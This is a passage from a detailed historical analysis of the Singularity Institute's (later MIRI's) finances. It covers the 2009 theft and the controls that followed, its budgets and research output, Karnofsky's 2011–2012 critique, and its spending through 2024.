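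The outcome of the criminal case is unknown. In spring 2011 a LessWrong commenter who seemed well informed wrote that, as they understood it, the case was still in court. The institute does not appear to have announced a plea, a verdict or a dismissal after that. The 2012 judgments don't show how the case ended, since someone can agree to repay money without being convicted of a crime.

### Where the accounts conflict

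On its 2009 return, the institute blamed "a contractor" for the theft, but in 2012 it blamed "two former employees". The later account is probably right that two people were involved, because Muehlhauser referred to court judgments against both. The newspaper entry also supports this, since conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and the police therefore evidently suspected in December 2009 that someone else was involved.

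The return is better evidence than Muehlhauser's statement of whether the person with access to the accounts was a contractor or an employee. Whoever prepared the return had to distinguish the two for tax purposes, while Muehlhauser arrived more than a year after the discovery and may have used "employees" loosely. The second person could have been a contractor or an employee.

The newspaper's $51,000 was an early figure, published about a month after the discovery. A LessWrong reader who found the entry in 2011 inferred that the institute had later uncovered more losses, which is the most likely explanation. The police may instead have been able to connect only $51,000 with the person they arrested, which would mean someone else took the other $67,803. Either way, $118,803 is the better figure for the total, because the institute had months to go through its accounts before it filed the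 return.

Muehlhauser dated the theft to 2010 in a comment of May 2012, but this must be a slip, because the police had already arrested someone in 2009, and he gave the correct year in July. The thefts were discovered in November 2009, but it is less clear when they began, because the institute has not published the dates of the withdrawals.

Sources also disagree about whether the legal action was civil or criminal. Reinhart's draft mentioned a suit for restitution, which suggests a civil case. A commenter on Reinhart's finished review wrote that the institute had pressed criminal charges instead of suing, because it wanted people inside the organisation to know that it would go to the police. Another commenter said it was a criminal case. The arrest shows that there was a criminal case, at least at the start. The stipulated judgments look like the result of civil claims, although a criminal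 court can also order a defendant to repay a victim. The institute probably went to the police first and sought the money in civil court as well, either from the beginning or once it became clear that the criminal case would not return it quickly.

### What the institute had to report

On Form 990, a charity must state whether it became aware during the year of a "significant diversion" of its assets, which includes theft and embezzlement. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described the rule as covering diversions of more than $250,000, and by that standard the institute could have answered no.

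The full test is much stricter for small charities. Under the IRS's instructions for the form, a diversion is significant if it exceeds the smallest of three amounts: $250,000, 5 percent of the year's gross receipts, or 5 percent of total assets at the end of the year. The charity has to count the whole loss, even if it has recovered some of the money. For the institute, the receipts test alone gives:

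5% × $631,794 = $31,590

The loss was almost four times that. The assets test was probably stricter, because 5 percent of the institute's net assets of $169,602 at the end of 2009 was $8,480, though its total assets would have been somewhat higher. Even a loss of $51,000, the figure in the newspaper, would have required a report.

Yudkowsky, in the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, recalled that the board had discussed the likely damage to the institute's reputation and decided to report the theft anyway. The board did not want secrets that others could expose, and it felt it owed donors the truth. Yudkowsky had also read that people who embezzle from charities typically steal from several before one accepts the embarrassment and prosecutes.

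The law required the board to report the theft on its tax return, but the board chose to call the police and email its supporters, and it did both within about a month. Those decisions deserve more credit than the tax filing. Yudkowsky's last reason was also good, if what he had read was true, because a charity that quietly dismisses a thief gives the next employer no warning.

Muehlhauser expected donors to punish the institute for its openness. He knew of another charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody. One reader objected that a charity should still answer for a loss it has honestly reported. Muehlhauser agreed, and said he was only lamenting what he thought would happen.

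The institute's income shows little sign of such a punishment. The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge opened in the same month as the arrest and Vassar's email, and it reached its $100,000 goal. Contributions in 2010 were higher than the institute's gross receipts from all sources in 2009. But most of the donors may not have known about the theft, which weakens this evidence. At least one person did react as Muehlhauser feared. When a LessWrong reader told a friend studying accounting and finance about the theft, the friend said he would never give to a charity without audited accounts.

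### The size of the loss

The theft was equal to 19 percent of the institute's gross receipts for 2009. For a charity that size, it was a serious loss:

| Comparison | Amount ($) | The theft as a share or multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts in 2009 | 631,794 | 19% |
| What net assets would have been at the end of 2009 without the theft | 288,405 | 41% |
| Donors' half of the 2010 challenge | 100,000 | 1.2 times |
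| One month of the Visiting Fellows program | 15,000 | 7.9 months |
| A year of Anna Salamon's salary, at the 2011 rate | 36,000 | 3.3 years |

The institute lost more in the theft than donors other than the challenge's backers gave that winter.

The institute survived the theft without any obvious cut in its work. In December 2009, weeks after the discovery, it began accepting fellows year-round. Because its income was growing quickly, it had more than made up the loss by the end of 2010.

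### The weak control and what replaced it

The contractor needed access to the accounts. The mistake was that nobody else checked them often or carefully enough. A common safeguard is to have one person make payments and another compare them with the bank statements. A very small charity may not have enough staff for this, but a board member can read the statements instead.

If the thefts were spread over a full year, they averaged about $9,900 a month, roughly a fifth of what the institute spent on everything else. Someone who knew its bills would probably have noticed that much missing from a monthly statement. If the period was shorter, the monthly amounts were larger and should have been even easier to spot.

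The institute changed its controls over the next two and a half years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Willey becomes chief compliance officer |
| February 2010 | The board begins to meet every month |
| December 2010 | Willey begins to compile monthly financial reports |
| By spring 2011 | Only the president and the chief operating officer have the access the contractor had; board members can view accounts online and review transactions at their monthly meetings |
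| By May 2012 | The institute has combined its bank accounts, and three or four people check them regularly |
| July 2012 | The institute is interviewing bookkeepers |

The dates for spring 2011 come from comments on Reinhart's two drafts by people who appeared to know the institute well, though one said they did not know all the details. The changes these commenters described addressed the right weakness by reducing the number of people who could take money and increasing the number who could see whether any was missing.

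The new arrangement still relied on Willey and Vassar, the two people with full access. Willey, the chief operating officer, also prepared the monthly reports, and Vassar sat on the board that reviewed the transactions. The independent check therefore came from the other board members, especially the three donors, who could look at the bank's own records without asking Willey or Vassar. If the donors had been able to see only Willey's reports, the institute would have repeated part of its original mistake with a more trusted person.

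The board had been reviewing transactions since at least the spring of 2011, before Muehlhauser and Louie Helm took up staff posts that September. Muehlhauser's comment of May 2012 was slightly misleading about this. He contrasted the institute before September 2011 with the institute of 2012, and placed the theft in the earlier period and the new checks in the later one. A reader could conclude that nobody had fixed the problem until he arrived.

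His claims about bookkeeping were better supported. Before September 2011, he wrote, the institute had not followed best practice and had ignored its accountant's recommendations. It is surprising that this continued for almost two years after a theft of this size. The board seems to have focused on preventing another theft and put off improving the bookkeeping in general.

In July 2012, the story of the accounting student prompted a discussion of whether the institute should be audited. A representative, apparently Muehlhauser, replied that an outside accountant already prepared its tax returns, but that its books were not yet orderly enough for an audit. Cleaning up the books and auditing them would both cost money, and he offered to let donors restrict their gifts to these purposes. Another reader advised against this, because restricted gifts are a nuisance for a charity to manage, and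 someone who doesn't trust a charity to spend money well should not give to it at all. That is good general advice, but it does not suit a donor who doubts the accounts themselves.

Yudkowsky added that the institute had recently passed an IRS audit, and that the IRS standard was for charities to start outside audits once donations reached $2 million a year. The $2 million threshold is California's, and it is based on revenue. The institute was below it, so the rule did not require it to have an audit. But passing an IRS audit was not a substitute for an outside audit, because the IRS examines whether a charity has followed tax law, and a charity can do that while someone is stealing from it.

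An annual audit would also have been slow to catch this theft, because auditors usually start after the year has ended, and by then the money might have been gone for months. For a charity spending about half a million dollars a year, giving a board member a login to the bank account was cheaper than an audit and probably more effective.

### What the theft said about the institute's judgment

Some LessWrong readers thought the theft reflected badly on the institute leaders' work teaching people to reason better. One called it "totally embarrassing" that a group trying to protect humanity could not protect itself from such an ordinary danger. Another asked why it was embarrassing for an organisation working on one kind of risk to fall victim to another.

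The critic answered first that an organisation needs money to do its work, so anyone who believed the institute was making human extinction less likely should also believe that the theft had made it slightly more likely. The critic's second answer was that the institute had said its methods would help people with everyday goals as well as with AI, and keeping money safe is one of those goals. The second answer is much stronger, because the first shows only that the loss mattered, and a careful organisation can also suffer a loss that matters.

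A third reader described the problem as one of imagination. Careful reasoning can help people choose between possibilities they have thought of, but it can't lead them to one they haven't. Someone else compared this with the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed the crew during a ground test. In a film about it, an astronaut tells senators that everyone had worried about a fire in space and nobody had imagined one on the launch pad.

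This explanation is too kind to the institute. Accountants have long assumed that people with access to money may steal it, and ordinary bookkeeping rules exist partly for that reason. The institute's staff could have learned of the danger from a basic guide to running a charity, or from someone who had run one.

In 2012 Muehlhauser listed monitoring funds among the things that *Nonprofits for Dummies* would have told the institute to do. He wrote that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality", not a lack of money. Yudkowsky had argued that the institute's recent improvements depended on higher funding. He later explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Funding had kept it going until it found someone who could. This helps explain why the institute was badly managed for so long, but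 checking its bank statements would have needed almost no money.

Other readers worried that code could be stolen too. One argued that stealing code was not much harder than stealing from a bank account, so anyone who took the dangers of AI seriously should expect the institute's security to be as strict as that of a laboratory handling the deadliest viruses. Someone conceded in reply that one failure of internal controls made future failures more likely, but pointed out that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did their AI work separately from the institute's other activities. People usually criticised Yudkowsky for being too secretive about that work, not too careless. Another reader was at least 95 percent confident that the rules for handling code would be far stricter than those for money.

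The institute was not close to building an AI in 2011, so it had little dangerous code to steal. But the theft was a poor sign for its ability to protect such code later. The contractor misused legitimate access, which secrecy towards outsiders does not prevent. Strict written rules might not have helped either, unless someone checked that people followed them.

Some critics also wanted more documents. One asked for the police report, the contractor's name and the contract, and suspected the institute was withholding information because it was embarrassing. The institute had good reasons not to name a suspect during a criminal case, but it could have explained how long the thefts had lasted and what it had changed. Instead, donors had to learn about the new controls from comments on someone else's review.

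### How common such losses are

In October 2013 the *Washington Post* published an investigation into theft and fraud at American nonprofits. According to KQED, the newspaper found more than 1,000 organisations that had reported a significant diversion on their tax returns between 2008 and 2012, including nearly 50 in the San Francisco area. These were a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of nonprofits that file returns each year.

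The true number of thefts was certainly higher. Some charities never discover a theft, and Muehlhauser's example suggests that others hide it. The *Post* found that many charities that reported a loss gave few details or none. But not every case on its list was a theft. Marin General Hospital reported that the organisation that previously controlled it had improperly taken more than $100 million, which was closer to a dispute between institutions. KQED removed one group from its local list after learning that someone had stolen some of the group's checks but the group had lost no money.

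The Tides Foundation, a San Francisco grant-maker, had a loss much more like the institute's. In March 2008 it discovered that a long-serving employee had stolen about $135,000 over three years, using fake invoices, emails and progress reports for nonexistent projects. Tides was far larger than the institute and had more experience handling money, yet it still missed the fraud for that long. The Tides employee went to some trouble to deceive it, though, and the institute has published nothing to suggest that its own contractor needed to.

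A reader who had worked with several nonprofits thought the institute's management looked normal for a young charity, since many take years to learn basic administration. Joe Stephens, who co-wrote the *Post* investigation, said that being a victim did not make an organisation bad, but that donors should ask what had happened and what it had done to prevent a repeat. By 2011 the institute could give a reasonable account of its preventive measures, but it never fully explained in public what had happened.

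## What the budget could and could not support

By February 2011 the Singularity Institute had made up the money it lost to theft and was spending about $500,000 a year, apparently not counting the Summit. Four salaries and the Visiting Fellows program took about four-fifths of that. The rest had to cover everything else, from accounting to plane tickets.

### A worked budget for early 2011

The first two lines below use figures that staff gave Karnofsky. Staff did not itemise their other costs, so the third line is the remainder.

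| Item | Yearly cost ($) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four full-time salaries | 226,000 | 45% |
| Visiting Fellows program, at $15,000 a month | 180,000 | 36% |
| Everything else | 94,000 | 19% |
| Total | 500,000 | 100% |

The employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, at 7.65 percent, would have taken about $17,000 of the $94,000. That leaves $77,000, or roughly $6,400 a month, for health insurance, office costs, lawyers, travel, websites and any pay for Anissimov, Helm and Shulman. If each of the three had received a fellow's stipend of $18,000 a year, about $23,000 would have been left for the other expenses.

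Not much of the budget went to research on AI. Staff listed the pay of seven people, of whom only Salamon, de Blanc and Rayhawk worked mainly on research or on getting it published. Together they cost about $96,000 a year, a fifth of the budget. Staff described the fellows program mainly as a way to bring interesting people to the institute for a few months, but counting all of it as research would raise the figure to $216,000, or 43 percent.

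The budget was tight, but the institute received $756,002 in contributions in 2010, about $256,000 more than this budget. It could have hired several people at its usual salaries without touching its savings. It spent more in 2011, about $674,000 after subtracting program revenue from total expenses as a rough way to exclude the Summit.

### What the money bought

The institute's early writing cost little. Timelines dates the first full version of *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document about designing an AI with good goals, to June 2001. Yudkowsky followed it with a draft on the structure of general intelligence in 2002 and an essay on probability in 2003. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The institute spent less than $100,000 a year from 2002 to 2004, so the last three works and most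 of the work on Flare, a programming language that failed, cost less than $300,000 altogether.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky by then directed, reviewed the institute before giving it $500,000. The review gave the institute a good deal of credit for its early work on the value alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would endorse. Open Philanthropy knew of the institute writing about the problem publicly and in depth as early as 2001, and believed very few others were paying it much attention then. The credit was for raising the problem early, which costs much less than solving it.

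Between 2005 and 2009, the institute held the first four Summits, and Yudkowsky wrote his chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and the essays that became known as the Sequences. He finished the essays in April 2009, after about two and a half years. He was probably paid around $200,000 over that time, judging by his estimated salary for 2008 and the 20 percent raise he received that year. The essays run to roughly a million words, so this comes to about 20 cents a word. They were also the first material on LessWrong, which had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010.

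Academic output was much thinner. Reinhart reproduced a list of ten papers and talks from 2009. Four were presentations at the institute's own Summit, and four were papers for conferences on computing and philosophy. The other two were an invited talk by Salamon at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and a mathematical paper by de Blanc.

The institute spent $2.9 million from 2010 to 2012, which paid for the Summits, the fellows, the early development of CFAR and a push to publish. In May 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the institute would have more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all previous years combined, though it had published so few that this total was not hard to beat. He had a dozen papers in progress, and remote collaborators were doing 80 to 95 percent of the hours on each. One LessWrong reader found it suspicious that he would put his name on so many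 papers with so little involvement. But Muehlhauser said he directed every step and would write the final drafts himself, which is closer to running a small research group than to lending his name.

The first research workshop, on logic, probability and reflection, lasted eight days in November 2012. The second, in April 2013, lasted three weeks. If all 12 participants stayed throughout, they did 36 person-weeks of work, about as much as one full-time researcher does in eight months. The November workshop led to a new approach to probability in mathematics. By October 2013, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers involved, had presented the latest version at Harvard and was writing it up for a journal.

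The cost of the workshops is unclear. MIRI spent $400,704 in 2013 on everything other than pay. Divided among that year's five workshops, this gives an upper limit of about $80,000 each, but they must have cost less because the same money also covered rent, travel and other expenses.

### The comparison with Oxford

*SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011) compared the institute with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kaj Sotala, who was writing for MIRI by 2013, wanted to know which would make better use of his donations. He counted only finished products and left out successful fundraisers and new staff.

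| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15, including talks, working papers and one piece of software |
| Citations by September 2011 | 74, for the articles and one technical report | 1 |
| Lectures and presentations | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Own events | 3 | A Summit each year, and others |
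| Money | About $711,000 from October 2008 to September 2009 | $628,000 in 2009 |

Sotala thought FHI's achievements looked "a lot more impressive overall" than the Singularity Institute's, though less focused on AI. He thought the Sequences might have more influence than both groups' papers combined, but saw no good way to measure this.

The citation gap is partly misleading. One FHI article, on drugs and other ways of improving human thinking, accounted for 39 of the 74 citations, and a draft had been online since 2006. Without it, FHI still leads by 35 to 1. Many of the other papers were too recent to have been cited much.

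The cost comparison is less reliable. A reader estimated FHI's budget by doubling its donations, which made up about half of its funding according to its annual report. FHI also had research associates paid by other institutions, so some of its output cost it nothing. But it had to pay its university for office space and other services, and Bostrom and one colleague were its only research staff for half of the period.

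The two groups probably differed most in what they spent their money on. The institute seems to have devoted about a fifth of its income to research in early 2011. If it did the same in 2009, its papers cost roughly $125,000 a year. FHI would then have had more than five times as much money for research, but it produced less than four times as many articles and chapters. By that measure the institute's papers were cheaper than FHI's, but they had almost no academic readers, and few had gone through the kind of review that journals require.

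Muehlhauser, then a research fellow, argued in the comments that the two groups complemented each other. FHI had Oxford's credibility, he wrote, while the institute was free to try odd things that turned out to attract people, such as a Harry Potter novel. This fairly describes where the institute was strongest, but it also means that a donor who mainly wanted academic research had good reason to prefer FHI.

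### What it could not buy

The most expensive thing the institute could not afford was a team to build a Friendly AI. Staff told Karnofsky that this could cost "several million dollars per year" once the right people and groundwork were in place. At $3 million a year, all donations from 2010 to 2013, a total of $3,755,687, would have paid for 15 months of the team's work and nothing else.

In 2016 Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, told Open Philanthropy that $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. If the lower budget was for the smaller team, with 13 researchers, this is about $230,000 per researcher, including overheads. At that rate, the institute's record spending of $1.3 million in 2012 would have supported five or six researchers, with nothing left for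 the Summit.

Paying competitive salaries was also difficult. Reinhart warned in 2011 that the institute would face high costs in recruiting top programmers and academics. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, someone who seemed to know the institute's pay believed that everyone except Yudkowsky earned between $42,000 and $48,000. Another reader calculated that $48,000 came to about $3,000 a month after tax. Rent for a one-bedroom apartment near Berkeley would take half of that and food another $600, leaving $900. The reader thought this was comfortable for a young person with no dependents.

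That may be right, but it is a low standard for recruiting a programmer who could earn far more elsewhere. MIRI's later tax returns give an idea of what it costs to compete. In 2019 it paid one programmer, Edward Kmett, $428,513, according to ProPublica. This was $192 more than the institute had paid its entire staff in 2012.

The institute came closer to being able to afford a year's reserves. To cover a year at its current rate of spending, it would have needed another $525,000 at the end of 2011 and another $562,000 at the end of 2012. Donors were unlikely to give that much extra, but the institute could have let its costs grow more slowly. If it had increased spending in 2011 only by the extra revenue from the Summit, and kept all other spending at the 2010 level, it would have ended the year with about $618,000, or nearly ten months of reserves instead of five. So reserves were short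 before 2013 partly because the institute grew quickly.

### Was money the limit?

Charity evaluators distinguish between doing good work and having room for more funding, meaning a good use for extra money now. In February 2011, about two weeks after they had finished raising $250,000 through the Tallinn–Evans challenge, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They mentioned Vassar's Persistent Problems Group and possibly better facilities.

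Karnofsky concluded that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors, then asked whether existing donors should keep giving. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival, but he doubted that the institute had the right team or approach. He wanted to see it achieve something that many had tried and few had managed, such as a successful product in speech recognition or translation. Staff replied that publishing general knowledge about building AI could be dangerous, and that the institute had less to show because it had changed direction several times.

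He had expressed doubts earlier, in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post about the institute. There he argued with Nick Beckstead about whether a tiny chance of preventing human extinction could justify a donation. Beckstead compared donating to voting. A single vote has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects so many people. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and that this would be enough to justify them.

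Karnofsky answered that he would gladly pay to avoid a small risk if he trusted the estimate, but that he had no basis for any estimate in the institute's case. This is a better objection than saying the odds are low, because if nobody can say whether a donation makes success slightly more likely, slightly less likely or neither, the size of the potential benefit does not settle whether to donate. Beckstead replied that people can often be confident a probability is above some low threshold without knowing it exactly. That argument works for the existence of the risk, but less well for whether a particular small charity will reduce it.

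In early 2012 a reader asked whether his view had changed. He replied that in the 2011 interview the institute had implied it had no room for more funding. He said its representatives had since implied the opposite, but had not shown interest in explaining this to him in detail.

#### Karnofsky's case against the organisation

Karnofsky (2012) set out his full criticism on LessWrong that May, and part of it concerned AI itself. He thought that an AI built on a theory of Friendliness would probably still go wrong, because nobody could test the theory before relying on it. He also thought the institute had neglected the possibility of AI "tools", which would recommend actions to people without carrying them out. If he was right, a Friendly AI team would have been a poor use of money even for a charity that could afford one.

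The rest of Karnofsky's case was about the institute's staff. A charity that repeats a proven activity, such as distributing bed nets, can be judged by counting what it delivers. The institute was attempting something nobody had done, so donors had to rely much more on whether its staff seemed capable. He looked for signs of ability and found few. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post that copied this part for separate discussion, gives his reasons in full.

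He wrote that the institute's claims, if true and well argued, should have won more impressive supporters. He gave little weight to the support of Thiel and Kurzweil, because what he had heard both men say in public seemed to conflict with the institute's views. The institute's output per person looked low to him, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays but did not think they proved that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play it. He also cited the 2009 theft and compared it with that year's budget of $541,080.

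He warned donors not to estimate what a new organisation might achieve by picturing the successful ones they already knew, since most failures are forgotten. He would therefore have been wary of a badly run charity even if he had fully accepted its mission. He preferred that supporters put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds gifts until the donor recommends a charity.

Jaan Tallinn had already defended the institute to him. In correspondence that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn valued the Summit as a place to discuss such ideas. But he too wanted more research, including work on tools such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that the value of such tools was hard to judge so long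 before anyone might need them.

#### The replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's post and agreed with much of its criticism of the institute's past management. In a comment under the post, he listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a donor database, monthly progress reports and a record of what each large project cost. Staff shared work logs with him, and he met each of them regularly. The institute had also hired Rachael Briggs, a philosopher, to explain Yudkowsky's ideas on decision theory in a form that academics would recognise. He said the list showed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of organisation.

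Muehlhauser said that many of the changes had cost very little, so a lack of money does not explain why they had taken so long. One list of open research problems had taken him 16 hours. Other changes, such as paying for research papers and a new website, cost less than projects the institute had already funded, including apartments in downtown Berkeley for later groups of fellows. He had no management experience when he became director, so he read what experts recommended and telephoned the institute's advisers. Most said that nobody from the institute had asked for their advice before.

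He did blame a lack of money for one important failing, the absence of a Friendly AI team. In his longer reply that July, he explained that the institute had concentrated on attracting supporters because it did not yet have the money or the people for such a team. It needed at least a few million dollars a year and enough interested people to include a few exceptional mathematicians. The essays, the Harry Potter story and the Summit were meant to provide both.

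This explanation answers Karnofsky's complaint that the activities did not match the goal, and the institute's writing did bring in donors. But if the institute had been deliberately building up to a multimillion-dollar team, its staff should have had an easy answer when Karnofsky asked in 2011 what they would do with more money. The institute had no strategic plan at the time, so the explanation probably describes what the activities achieved better than it describes how anyone chose them.

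Yudkowsky put more weight on funding. He thought it had kept the institute going through its management failures and let it take risks on new people, such as keeping Muehlhauser on before anyone knew he would become director. He also thought the world needed a group of specialists in AI risk, and that the institute could provide one when it had enough money to find and recruit them.

This is a strong argument for having spare money. A charity can't choose when a good director will turn up, and if it spends every dollar on existing projects, it can't afford to hire a promising person who does. But keeping an intern for a few more months would have used only a fraction of the 2010 surplus.

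Some comments under the post suggest that the institute was also bad at recognising the help it was offered. A commenter with inside knowledge of the fellows program recalled an internal scoring system that gave credit for conference papers and popularity on LessWrong, but not for finding ways to improve the organisation. When this person offered to help run the institute, they were told that they were "too competent" and should do something more useful, such as start another business. Another commenter remembered that Salamon read beginners' books on management and productivity while she ran the program, but had not thought to read one about running a nonprofit.

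The replies did not persuade Karnofsky. He later wrote that the broader the institute made its mission, the more impressive its team had to be, because a donor had fewer definite results to check. He also thought the institute should be compared with every charity asking for money, whereas he understood Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to be comparing it only with others working on the same risk. Their comparison was more useful for a donor who had already decided to spend money on AI risk, but even that donor would have had to consider FHI, or saving the money for a better organisation.

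#### Which side the record supports

The financial record for early 2011 mostly supports Karnofsky. The institute had a surplus, no plan for using more money, and several management problems that were inexpensive to fix but that it had neglected for years. Another $100,000 would probably have gone into the bank or into more of the same programs.

His criticism is less convincing as a reason to stop giving after May 2012, because the new managers had already made many of the changes he wanted by then. He partly acknowledged this and said he would not be surprised to see improvement. Donors as a group evidently didn't take his advice, since contributions to the institute rose by more than half in 2012 and by another third in 2013.

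Money limited the Friendly AI team and affected whom the institute could recruit. A mathematician or programmer might never apply for a job paying $45,000, so a lack of funds partly explained the apparent shortage of suitable people. But MIRI spent only $702,093 in 2013 while it held far more than that in savings. If good researchers had been waiting for an offer, it could have hired several. It may have been cautious about promising long-term jobs after one good year, but finding the right people still seems to have been at least as hard as paying them.

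By 2016 the institute could say much more precisely what a larger budget would buy. It explained this to Open Philanthropy, which calculated that $1.5 million a year would let the institute hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy gave a third of that, for one year, because the research did not convince its reviewers. They thought the papers they examined represented about as much progress as a bright graduate student might make in one to three years without supervision. One paper impressed its reviewer, though, and MIRI had predicted that people without much time to discuss the work would be unimpressed. Beckstead led the investigation, Karnofsky was one of the reviewers, and eight outside academics also took part. The reviewers' verdict suggests that the larger budget of 2015, $1.65 million, had not solved the problem of research quality.

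### The turn to mathematics in 2013

MIRI announced in April 2013 that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. In October, its leaders explained the decision in a conversation with Karnofsky and two AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

Yudkowsky's reason was that nobody else was going to solve the problem, so MIRI should gather people who could work on it and find the money to pay them. Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI needed to start making progress, but he also had other reasons. He thought that technical problems attracted more talented people than strategy did, that academics took them more seriously, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by people who had tried to design a safe system. MIRI also no longer had to do everything itself,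 since CFAR was teaching rationality and FHI was studying strategy.

The guests were sceptical. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also doubted that safety had to be built into an AI from the beginning. Amodei asked whether an AI would be dangerous just because one part, such as its vision, came from a statistical method that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable with such a part if it only learned about the world and did not decide how the AI should change itself. He was much less hopeful about making a complete AI safe after someone else had designed it.

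MIRI took up research full-time in the year its spending almost halved. It could do this because mathematics is cheap compared with running a public conference. The Summit needed speakers, a large venue and organisers, while a workshop needed a room, whiteboards, and food and beds for perhaps a dozen visitors. Many visitors had jobs elsewhere, so MIRI could bring them in for a week without paying them a year's salary. A workshop cost at most $80,000, little more than a quarter of the last Summit's probable cost.

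The low spending also shows how small the research effort still was. In October Yudkowsky said that Muehlhauser, Helm and Malo Bourgon, who then worked in operations, were handling administration and organising workshops. His own next task was to describe a set of open problems, perhaps starting on Facebook. MIRI had changed its aims, but it was still mostly a small office that brought researchers together.

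### The scale of the budget

From 2010 to 2013 the institute spent $3,616,605. MIRI spent $6,508,701 in 2024 alone, 1.8 times as much. To account for inflation, the table also gives the earlier amounts in 2024 dollars, converted using yearly averages of the US consumer price index.

| Year | Spending ($) | Multiplier | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 644,669 | 1.44 | 927,000 |
| 2011 | 955,744 | 1.39 | 1,333,000 |
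| 2012 | 1,314,099 | 1.37 | 1,795,000 |
| 2013 | 702,093 | 1.35 | 945,000 |
| Total | 3,616,605 | | 5,001,000 |

After this adjustment, MIRI still spent 30 percent more in 2024 than in those four years combined. Its 2024 spending was 3.6 times the 2012 figure and almost seven times the 2013 figure. But the index tracks the prices of ordinary household goods and services. If salaries for AI researchers rose faster than those prices, as seems likely, the older budgets could pay for more than the adjusted figures suggest.

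MIRI spent $4,895,175 on pay and benefits in 2024, three-quarters of its total spending, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. It reported 28 employees, which gives an average of about $175,000 each. In early 2011, the four full-time employees earned an average of $56,500 excluding benefits, or about $79,000 in 2024 dollars.

MIRI's annual spending first exceeded $3 million in 2018, when it reached $3.66 million, according to ProPublica. That was about $3.3 million in 2011 prices, so MIRI took seven years to reach the sort of budget that staff had described to Karnofsky. By 2024 it was spending about twice that, but the work it reported on its tax return was research on how governments could regulate AI, along with public communication about the danger. Its mission statement still included building a Friendly AI, and still only "as necessary".
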